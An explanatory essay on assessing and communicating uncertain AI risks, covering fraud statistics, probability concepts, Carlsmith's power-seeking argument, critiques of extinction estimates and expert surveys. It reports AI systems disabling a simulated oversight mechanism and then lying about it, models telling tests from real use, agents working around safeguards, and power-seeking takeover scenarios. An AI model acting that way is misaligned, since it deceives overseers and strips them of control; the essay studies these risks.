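# How uncertain future risks from AI are assessed and communicated to the public

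## Why some harms from AI are hard to assess

People who assess AI risk try to judge how likely a harm from artificial intelligence is and how severe it would be. For some harms, they can start from records of what has already happened. Other harms have never occurred, such as a lethal pandemic engineered with AI's help or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. For these, researchers, companies and governments rely instead on arguments, expert judgment, tests on AI systems, risk models and written scenarios. The public hears the results as warnings, percentages and dates.

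### Fraud and loss of control

Fraud is easier to assess. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the American public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that refer to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the year's complaints and 4% of its losses. Fake investments account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Criminals use AI to generate videos of celebrities endorsing a fund that does not exist, or to hold thousands of slightly different conversations with prospective victims.

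The FBI's count of losses to AI-enabled fraud is poor, with errors in both directions. The FBI notes that many victims do not realise AI played a part, so their losses are missing from the total. The count also includes complaints because they refer to AI, though some of those frauds would presumably have worked without it. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), a blog summary of the group's estimates. That is about seven times the FBI's figure. The group's estimate for all online scams is also about seven times what victims reported, which suggests that it applied the same correction for unreported crime throughout. A correction specific to AI fraud would have to account for victims who did not realise AI was involved.

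Even for this harm, the estimates differ by a factor of seven. But the harm already exists, so investigators can interview victims, banks can compare one year with the next, and a better survey would narrow the gap.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that draws on more than 100 experts, uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario would require three conditions at once. The systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, such as planning over long periods and evading oversight. They would need a propensity to use those capabilities in that way, either because someone directed them to or because training had given them goals nobody intended. And people would have to deploy them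 in settings that gave them the access and opportunity to do harm. Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The lack of loss-of-control cases so far is weak evidence that AI is safe in this respect. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the capabilities that a loss of control would require. If they were right, the years without a case gave no chance to observe whether systems with those capabilities would escape control.

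### What stands in the way of measurement

An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by dividing the number of past fires by the number of houses. The risk of losing control of AI is hard to estimate this way because no such loss has occurred, and there is no agreement on which systems to count. The count could include every AI system ever deployed, or only those above some level of ability, which may not exist yet.

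Harms from AI are also hard to assess because the technology changes within months. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents (systems that act on a computer with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so by the end of 2026 their account of current abilities is a year old. The International AI Safety Report (2025) had already begun to issue shorter updates between editions because the field was changing too quickly for an annual report to keep up.

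Researchers have no single agreed measure of how AI capabilities are changing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. It is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after that stage. But it does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it can miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

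The harm an AI system causes depends as much on people's decisions as on the technology. A model used as a customer service chatbot has few ways to affect the world, but the same model has many more if it can run code and use cloud computing. Companies choose which of these to build, often under pressure from competitors. Governments and users also respond to AI systems, and may respond to warnings about them. If a forecast of disaster leads a company to withdraw a system and no disaster follows, observers cannot tell from the outcome whether the forecast was wrong or the withdrawal prevented the disaster. Forecasts of fraud have a milder version of this problem because banks change their checks when scams spread, but the next year's complaints give some indication of the effect.

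Researchers can test only parts of a loss of control in a laboratory. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The result shows that such behaviour can occur under that instruction, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether a model could stay in control while people tried to stop it. Researchers cannot responsibly stage that kind of struggle. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

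### Risk, uncertainty and probability

Bengio and colleagues define *risk* as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a remote chance of something terrible can be a larger risk than a near-certain nuisance. *Existential risk*, the most severe kind, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who discuss AI often use *p(doom)* informally for their own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The event and date they have in mind vary, so two people who both say 10% hold different beliefs if one means extinction at any time and the other means a permanent loss of control by 2035.

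A risk estimate reflects two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance, such as not knowing how an ordinary die will land. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing what is printed on the die's faces.

Suppose a die is equally likely to be an ordinary one or a trick one with a six on every face. The probability that the first throw gives a six is ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1, or 7/12, about 58%. If the first throw gives a three, the die must be ordinary, and the probability of a six on the next throw falls to 1/6. If it gives a six, the probability of another six rises to 37/42, about 88%. If inspection had already shown the die to be ordinary, neither result would change the probability. Evidence can quickly remove epistemic uncertainty, so a probability that mostly reflects this kind of uncertainty may change a lot after one informative result.

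The 58% is a *subjective probability*, a number for how strongly a person expects an event that is not derived from observed frequencies. It has to follow the rules of probability, but a person who began by thinking the trick die unlikely would correctly calculate a lower figure. A p(doom) is also a subjective probability. Much of the uncertainty behind it is about how capable AI will become and what training does to a model's goals. These unknowns are like what is printed on the die, and there is no series of past throws to learn from.

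Two more terms are easy to confuse. A *scenario* is a description of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. A *forecast* is a statement of how likely a defined event is by a given date. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has written scenarios for AI in 2030, and Bengio and colleagues adopt four of them, all of which they consider plausible:

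- Progress stalls. AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of help. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.
- Progress slows. Systems are useful assistants that can handle longer tasks but cannot robustly learn new skills. Antibiotic discovery followed such a course after its early breakthroughs.
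- Progress continues. Systems complete many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month, as steadily improving computer chips would suggest.
- Progress accelerates. Systems match or surpass people at cognitive work, partly because AI speeds up AI research. The parallel is DNA sequencing, whose improvement itself sped up between 2000 and 2020.

The scenarios vary widely and have no probabilities attached. A pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite asked forecasters a related question, how likely it is that the next few years will include a two-year period with six years' worth of AI progress. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median probability of 20%, and generalist forecasters with good records gave 8%.

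Later evidence suggests that AI progress has not stalled. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met an internal threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The day before it told investors, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, and had called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a particular model, while the one to investors is a forecast of where the company's research is going. The people making that forecast have unusually good information and a large stake in the answer.

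### Four claims in one warning

Consider the sentence "Within ten years, AI will probably help someone start a lethal pandemic." It sounds like one claim and contains four.

The claim that an untrained person could use AI to cause harm with a biological weapon assumes, first, that AI systems will be able to guide that person through making a dangerous pathogen. Tests of what models know, and of how much they help people in a laboratory, provide evidence about this. The claim also assumes that this capability could cause the harm, which depends more on biology and logistics than on computer science. Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose AI can already supply expert-level laboratory instructions, but they find it hard to assess how much material barriers still hold back someone who wants such a weapon. Better instructions would be of little help to that person if the main difficulty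 is getting the materials.

Saying that a harm will "probably" happen is a claim about likelihood, which depends on how many people would try to cause the harm and how many of them the authorities would stop. Adding "within ten years" requires evidence about how fast models and defences improve.

Evidence that a harm is possible is often used to support claims about how likely it is or when it will happen. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how likely an attack is or when one might happen.

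A little arithmetic keeps the claims apart. If the harm cannot happen without the capability, then

P(harm by a date) = P(capability by that date) × P(harm by that date, given the capability).

Two people might both be 90% sure that AI will have a certain capability by 2035, and agree that a particular harm can't happen without it. If one thinks the harm has a 5% chance of happening once the capability arrives, and the other thinks it has a 50% chance, they should put the overall risk at 4.5% and 45% respectively. Debating the speed of AI progress wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it is about what happens after the capability arrives.

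### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to make decisions before most of these questions are settled, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

A California law may be an example of the early error. In September 2025 the state's governor signed an act that places duties on developers of "frontier models". According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the term covers general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, including later adjustments to the model. The idea was that the most capable models would take the most computing. Fourteen months later Anthropic disclosed that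 most of the models it had released in 2026, including some at the frontier of capability, had not exceeded that threshold. The forum user backslashN called this bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to that post suggests that the threshold may still catch the company's largest models. The California Legislature also acknowledged, in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law. Still, a threshold that looked reasonable in 2025 separated dangerous from harmless models less well by the end of 2026.

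Sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people, show the harm that waiting for better evidence can do. An OECD database of AI incidents shows a marked rise in cases involving AI-generated content since 2021. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them. Yet in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that there was still no systematic data on how frequent or severe the harm from AI-generated content is, partly because victims are reluctant to report it. A government that had insisted on complete statistics before acting would have left people unprotected for years and would still not have the statistics.

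Waiting produces some evidence about the harm from deepfakes. For loss of control, the only conclusive evidence that the harm can happen might be the harm itself, so waiting for proof could mean acting only after it has happened. This does not settle what governments should do, since a costly measure would also be a loss if the danger never existed.

### Who assesses and who speaks

Scientists in universities and public institutes publish their methods for assessing AI risk, but they often lack access to the strongest systems. AI companies have that access, but they also sell the systems. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI labs. It proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.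 It also plans to let outside evaluators check this information, but until they do, the public has to rely on the company's own account.

Governments run their own tests, collect reports and write the rules. Campaigners, from consumer groups to organisations that want AI development to stop, gather other people's findings and press for action on them.

Most people learn about these risks from journalists, who have to be brief. When the FBI published its figures in April 2026, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), from the Californian television station KTVU, said that the 22,364 complaints had "cost victims $893 million". The FBI's category was complaints that refer to AI, so the losses may not all have been caused by AI. Readers can check what was counted in the FBI's tables, but there are no such tables for a headline about human extinction, so readers who want to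 check one have to start by assessing the argument for it.

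## Arguments about harms that have never happened

When a harm has never happened, there are no cases to count, so any estimate of its risk has to come from reasoning. A sound argument is evidence because it should change what a person expects. Readers can check its premises, and whether the conclusion follows from them, without waiting for the harm to happen. It is less clear that an argument about something unprecedented can support a numerical estimate.

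### Three ways to justify a probability

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against relying on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic of a probability in only three ways: by pointing to past frequencies, by deriving the probability from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

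A frequency is calculated from a group of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. For car accidents, different choices of group might shift the result by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a group is harder for political events. When forecasters asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but they could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had left international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) or lose control of it, and that these are the main unknowns.

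A good theory of a process can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extend that relation to impacts large enough to threaten humanity. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how societies govern it, and no comparable physical law covers either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the ones behind asteroid estimates, and it doesn't show whether people could control such an AI.

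That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments about AI extinction differ by orders of magnitude. A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate may still have a good record on other questions, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a forecaster's record can fail to reveal a habit of overestimating very small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it while the other never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of scoring better.

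The figure of a trillion assumes that the two forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, which is still more than anyone is likely to make. The problem is worst for very small probabilities. Given enough similar questions, scoring would much sooner expose a forecaster who habitually says 30% when the true probability is 3%, but there are no similar questions to score for AI extinction.

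Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts, but not to their use in research or inside companies. They argue that when a government stops developers from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it takes something away from people who would have benefited, so it should give them a better reason than a guess.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments still have to decide whether to act against harms that have never happened. If a safety rule would cost $1 billion and reliably prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a simple comparison of expected costs favors the rule when the probability of the catastrophe without it is above 0.1%. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the probability is lower, even if she never names a figure. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that actions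 often express "bets" about the future without any explicit forecast. He prefers to state his own numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" makes disagreement harder to find, since one person may mean 1% by it and another 30%.

The minister doesn't need an exact probability, because being confident that it lies between 1% and 20% would be enough to answer her question. A range from one in a million to 20% would be too wide, and Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers face roughly that much uncertainty.

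A similar dispute took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible. The post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* criticises calls for drastic action on AI that rest on stories and improvised models instead of studies that other researchers have corroborated. A commenter replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that without good evidence it won't be evidence-based either. The post's author answered that the real alternative is to spend the money on something with proven benefits, and that general crisis preparation, which is national policy in Finland, would cover hypothetical AI threats at low cost. This advice works for a charity choosing between causes, but not for a regulator who has to approve or block a particular AI system and can't choose another cause instead.

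Officials have to act on some view of the risk, and they should say what that view is. But doing so doesn't make the available numbers more reliable, and an official who repeats "10%" as though someone had measured it misleads the public.

### Carlsmith's chain of six steps

The best way to judge such a number is to look at the argument behind it. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It examines one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently lose control of them. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith lists six things that would have to be true by 2070 for this to happen, and gives each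 a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
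| Damage: some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probability that all six hold is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith's reasons matter more than his exact probabilities. On alignment difficulty, he worries that developers choose models by their behavior in training and cannot directly see or control the models' objectives. But he thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that fifty years is a long time to work on the problem. On disempowerment, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of defeating humanity. But a world that had let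 things go that wrong would already be in poor shape, so he settles on a probability of 40%.

In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell from it which steps he had changed his mind about.

Some of the steps look more likely now than they did in 2021. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a person in the loop. A 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, points out that people have since done all three. Setting feasibility and incentives to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives an overall probability of 9.9%. The remaining uncertainty is then all about what the systems would do and whether people could stop them.

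### Would AI systems seek power?

Many people expect AI systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it supports much less than its defenders need. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that power would be useful to an AI system therefore doesn't show that the system will pursue it, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

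Some AI systems have learned goals that their designers did not intend. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that a system trained on writing about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make this kind of mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

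That answer is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, because an AI system, like a person, can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. The models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism when told to achieve a goal "at all costs" could presumably have explained why they should not. But Thorstad is right that no known case of a misdirected goal, including this one, comes close to overthrowing humanity.

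Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a simplified model, most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour keeping options open. Being switched off leads to a single outcome while staying on leads to many, so if the values are shuffled among the outcomes, the best one will usually require staying on.

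Thorstad replies that if this reasoning worked, designers could make most systems stop by replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, since there would then be more options inside the network than outside it. He also argues that we can learn little from the shuffling about a system that people have trained to have particular values. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street does not become more likely to harm her because there are many crimes he could commit.

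Thorstad attacks the claim that a *wide range* of intelligent agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Carlsmith's argument requires this only of some of the systems that many developers will build over several decades, so a weaker claim might be enough for him. He would still need a reason to expect that even a few systems would seek that much power and succeed.

Whether they would succeed depends only partly on AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, separates the hazard from what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. Vulnerability to an engineered virus depends on epidemiology and public health, while vulnerability to domination by AI depends on factors such as energy supplies, computer-part supply chains, and how resilient societies have been to domination in the past. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment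 depends on facts in these fields that AI researchers have not established.

### What multiplication does to the answer

Even when every step seems plausible, the product of their probabilities can mislead, because long chains make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. People are often reluctant to call anything 99% certain, so splitting an argument into more steps can lower the result without adding any information. Carlsmith was aware of this and also tried a version with three steps, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%. This is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. Using fewer steps can also hide how many things have to go wrong.

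A second difficulty is that the steps may share causes. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that the world is careless, in which case each of four steps has an 80% chance of happening, and a 50% chance that it is careful, in which case each has a 20% chance. Looked at separately, each step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the four gives 6%. The correct answer is

½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21.

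The multiplication was wrong because it ignored the evidence from earlier steps. If one step has happened, the world is probably careless, so the next step is more likely. With this correction, the four factors are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they can in principle account for this, but it is hard to imagine a world in which three bad things have already happened and then judge the fourth as someone living there would.

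A disaster that cost $1 trillion might also make disempowerment less likely, by frightening governments into action. Carlsmith gives nuclear power as a precedent, since high-profile accidents led countries like the United States to use less of it.

The chain also leaves out some risks, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system seeking power without meeting Carlsmith's definition. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His total doesn't cover people using AI to take power for themselves, or catastrophes in which AI systems don't seek power. 5% is therefore a lower bound on the existential risk from AI by 2070, provided his numbers aren't too high.

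These estimates could easily be too high or too low. When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end figures into the chain, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. This close agreement is less reassuring than it looks because, as Carlsmith warns, most of the people he talks to about these issues are unusually worried about them, which affects his thinking in ways that are difficult to correct for.

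The product is therefore a poor measurement, but the chain still helps locate disagreements. A reader who accepts every figure except the one for alignment, and would put that at 10% instead of 40%, gets a total of 1.3% and knows that the disagreement is about alignment.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Any such estimate also assumes that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

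P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possibility of a mistake. For very low estimates, the reliability of the argument can matter much more than the number it produces.

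A 0.1% chance that an argument has a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The error may be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

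Ord and colleagues study particle colliders more closely than any other case. Before physicists switched on a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared that it might create a kind of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about thirty steps. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

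The collider's safety case had a flaw. It drew on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. But people can only exist in places that have survived, so they would see much the same thing even if such collisions often caused disasters. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held.

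Physicists can make a safety case more robust by adding independent arguments. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they argued that any microscopic black holes would decay at once. In case that was wrong, they argued that black holes that did not decay would keep their electric charge, so any that were dangerous in a collider would also be dangerous in nature. In case both arguments were wrong, they argued that the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Together, these arguments are much better evidence than a single very small probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that analysis, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

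One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. People have at least described how a collider or an advanced AI system could cause a disaster.

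The correction also applies to arguments that the risk is very high. Suppose that someone argues that advanced AI is 99% likely to kill everyone. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 5% if it is. The total is

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.71.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can raise or lower a middling estimate. If Carlsmith's argument for a 5% risk has a 20% chance of being flawed, a reader who would otherwise put the risk at 1% ends up at 4.2%, while one who would otherwise put it at 20% ends up at 8%.

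The formula's weakness is that someone has to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this estimate should be for colliders. It is a subjective probability with no argument behind it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here too. But the formula can still limit how much this estimate affects the total. In the 99% example, the total must be between 69% and 99%, whatever estimate the reader uses.

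### How well academics argue about extinction

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed how the peer-reviewed literature handles existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" together with AI, and got 233 results. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the remaining abstracts, kept 110 papers for close reading and then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

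Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support in the papers they examined. A considerable share of the papers link loss of control to AI becoming conscious or self-aware, often without evidence that this could happen. The papers very often give dates and probabilities. One author estimated a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years and assumed that it would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Bareis and colleagues worry that such numbers make authors look like experts who can calculate the future. Almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, infrastructure and politics.

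The review gives good reasons to read this literature critically and lists questions to ask. Does the author rely on speculative criteria such as consciousness? Does the author switch from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can do most of what people can? Does the author have a financial or political interest in the subject?

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to something policymakers should prioritise, but their criticism tells us less about the risk itself than about the arguments for it. A paper can ignore chip supplies and still be right about the danger. Weak arguments leave a claim unsupported, but they do not show that it is false. The criticism about consciousness also does not apply to Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that AI systems plan and understand power.

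The sample has limits too. The reviewers acknowledge that the two databases don't contain every view in the field, and that critics of these ideas seem to publish elsewhere. Much of the case for taking the risk seriously also appeared outside them, in books, blogs and reports like Carlsmith's. The search ended in September 2024, so it covers nothing written about the much more capable systems of the past two years. The reviewers also use words like "many" and "almost no" to describe how common each pattern is, so readers can't tell whether a problem affects thirty papers or sixty.

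### The dispute over speculation

Bareis and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who had earlier criticized what he called "if and then" arguments in the ethics of nanotechnology. These arguments begin with a technology that might be possible if certain things happen, and then move on to its consequences and what we must do about them now. By the end, the "if" is forgotten and readers are worrying about a possibility as though it were on its way. An example in AI would be saying that a superintelligent system might escape human control, and then discussing only how to survive the escape.

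This is partly a criticism of an arithmetic error, treating the probability of harm *given* a technology as the probability of harm. Carlsmith's chain avoids that error by assigning a probability to every "if". It is harder to answer Nordmann's other concern, that attention is limited and time spent on an imagined future is taken from problems people already have. Salvaggio (2025) makes a similar case about AI policy in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*. He thinks policymakers should work out which harms are most likely, and points to biased automated decisions, for which there is already plenty of evidence. Progress since then has weakened his suggestion that many apparent improvements in AI were tricks of presentation, but his point about priorities doesn't depend on it. However, ranking harms by likelihood alone ignores how bad each would be.

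Speculation can also be right. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. A scientific consensus took roughly another eighty years to form, according to Planned Obsolescence, which uses the case to argue that "speculative" should not mean "obviously wrong".

The Arrhenius example is weaker evidence than it seems, because we remember him for having been right. In the same century Lord Kelvin, one of the most respected physicists alive, calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, largely because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. Both men reasoned carefully from the physics of their day, and their contemporaries would have struggled to tell which of them had missed something. Arguments about AI have no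 established theory to start from, so they are probably less reliable than either man's.

The essay in Planned Obsolescence is by someone who is very worried about AI and disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but who sympathises with their wish to keep speculation out of policy. It compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they contain useful information, because a system that admitted them would be easy to abuse. The author fears that looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible AI rules.

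Science may be too slow. In 2025, a randomised trial by the research group METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When the group tried to test newer tools, the design failed because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their usual tasks without AI. The author proposes doing much more research quickly, starting with the thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to finish a task.

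## What experts estimate when asked

Carlsmith's 5% came from one person working through one argument. To depend less on a single judgment, researchers ask many people for their probabilities and combine the answers, a practice called *expert elicitation*. The results for AI range from well under 1% to over 20%. Experts do disagree that much, but researchers also ask them about different events, over different periods and in different ways.

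### Surveys, panels and tournaments

In a survey, researchers send the same questions to a large group, and each person answers once and alone. A survey can reach thousands of people, but most will spend only a few minutes on a very hard question and can't ask what a term means. Small changes in wording can therefore change the results a lot.

A Delphi panel answers the same questions over several rounds. After each one, the organisers show the members everyone's answers and reasons, without names, and members may then revise their own answers. This lets someone who misread a definition correct the mistake, and lets members disagree with a famous colleague without doing so in public. But members may also move towards the middle answer just because they can see it, so closer agreement in the last round doesn't prove that they have learned anything.

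In a forecasting tournament, participants put probabilities on events with exact conditions and dates, and the organisers later score the forecasts against what happened. Scoring rewards *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% should occur. However, nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the person who made it.

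### The survey of 2023

The most quoted survey figure, a 5% chance of human extinction, dates from October 2023. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. About 18,500 people received an invitation and 2,778 (15%) responded, a normal rate for a survey of this size. The survey team offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely to reply.

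Each respondent to the extinction questions saw one of three versions. The broadest asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. A second version added "within the next 100 years" to that question, and the median was again 5%. The third asked only about catastrophes that result from people being unable to control AI, and the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because every catastrophe in the narrower question also counts in the broadest one. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the result. More likely, naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

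In another question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave extremely bad outcomes an average of 9%, compared with 16% on the broad extinction question. If anything, assuming that such machines will exist should have raised the figure.

Forecasts of dates varied even more with the wording of the question. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. On the first question alone, the estimate was 17 years when people named a year for each of several probabilities, and 34 years when they named a probability for each of several years.

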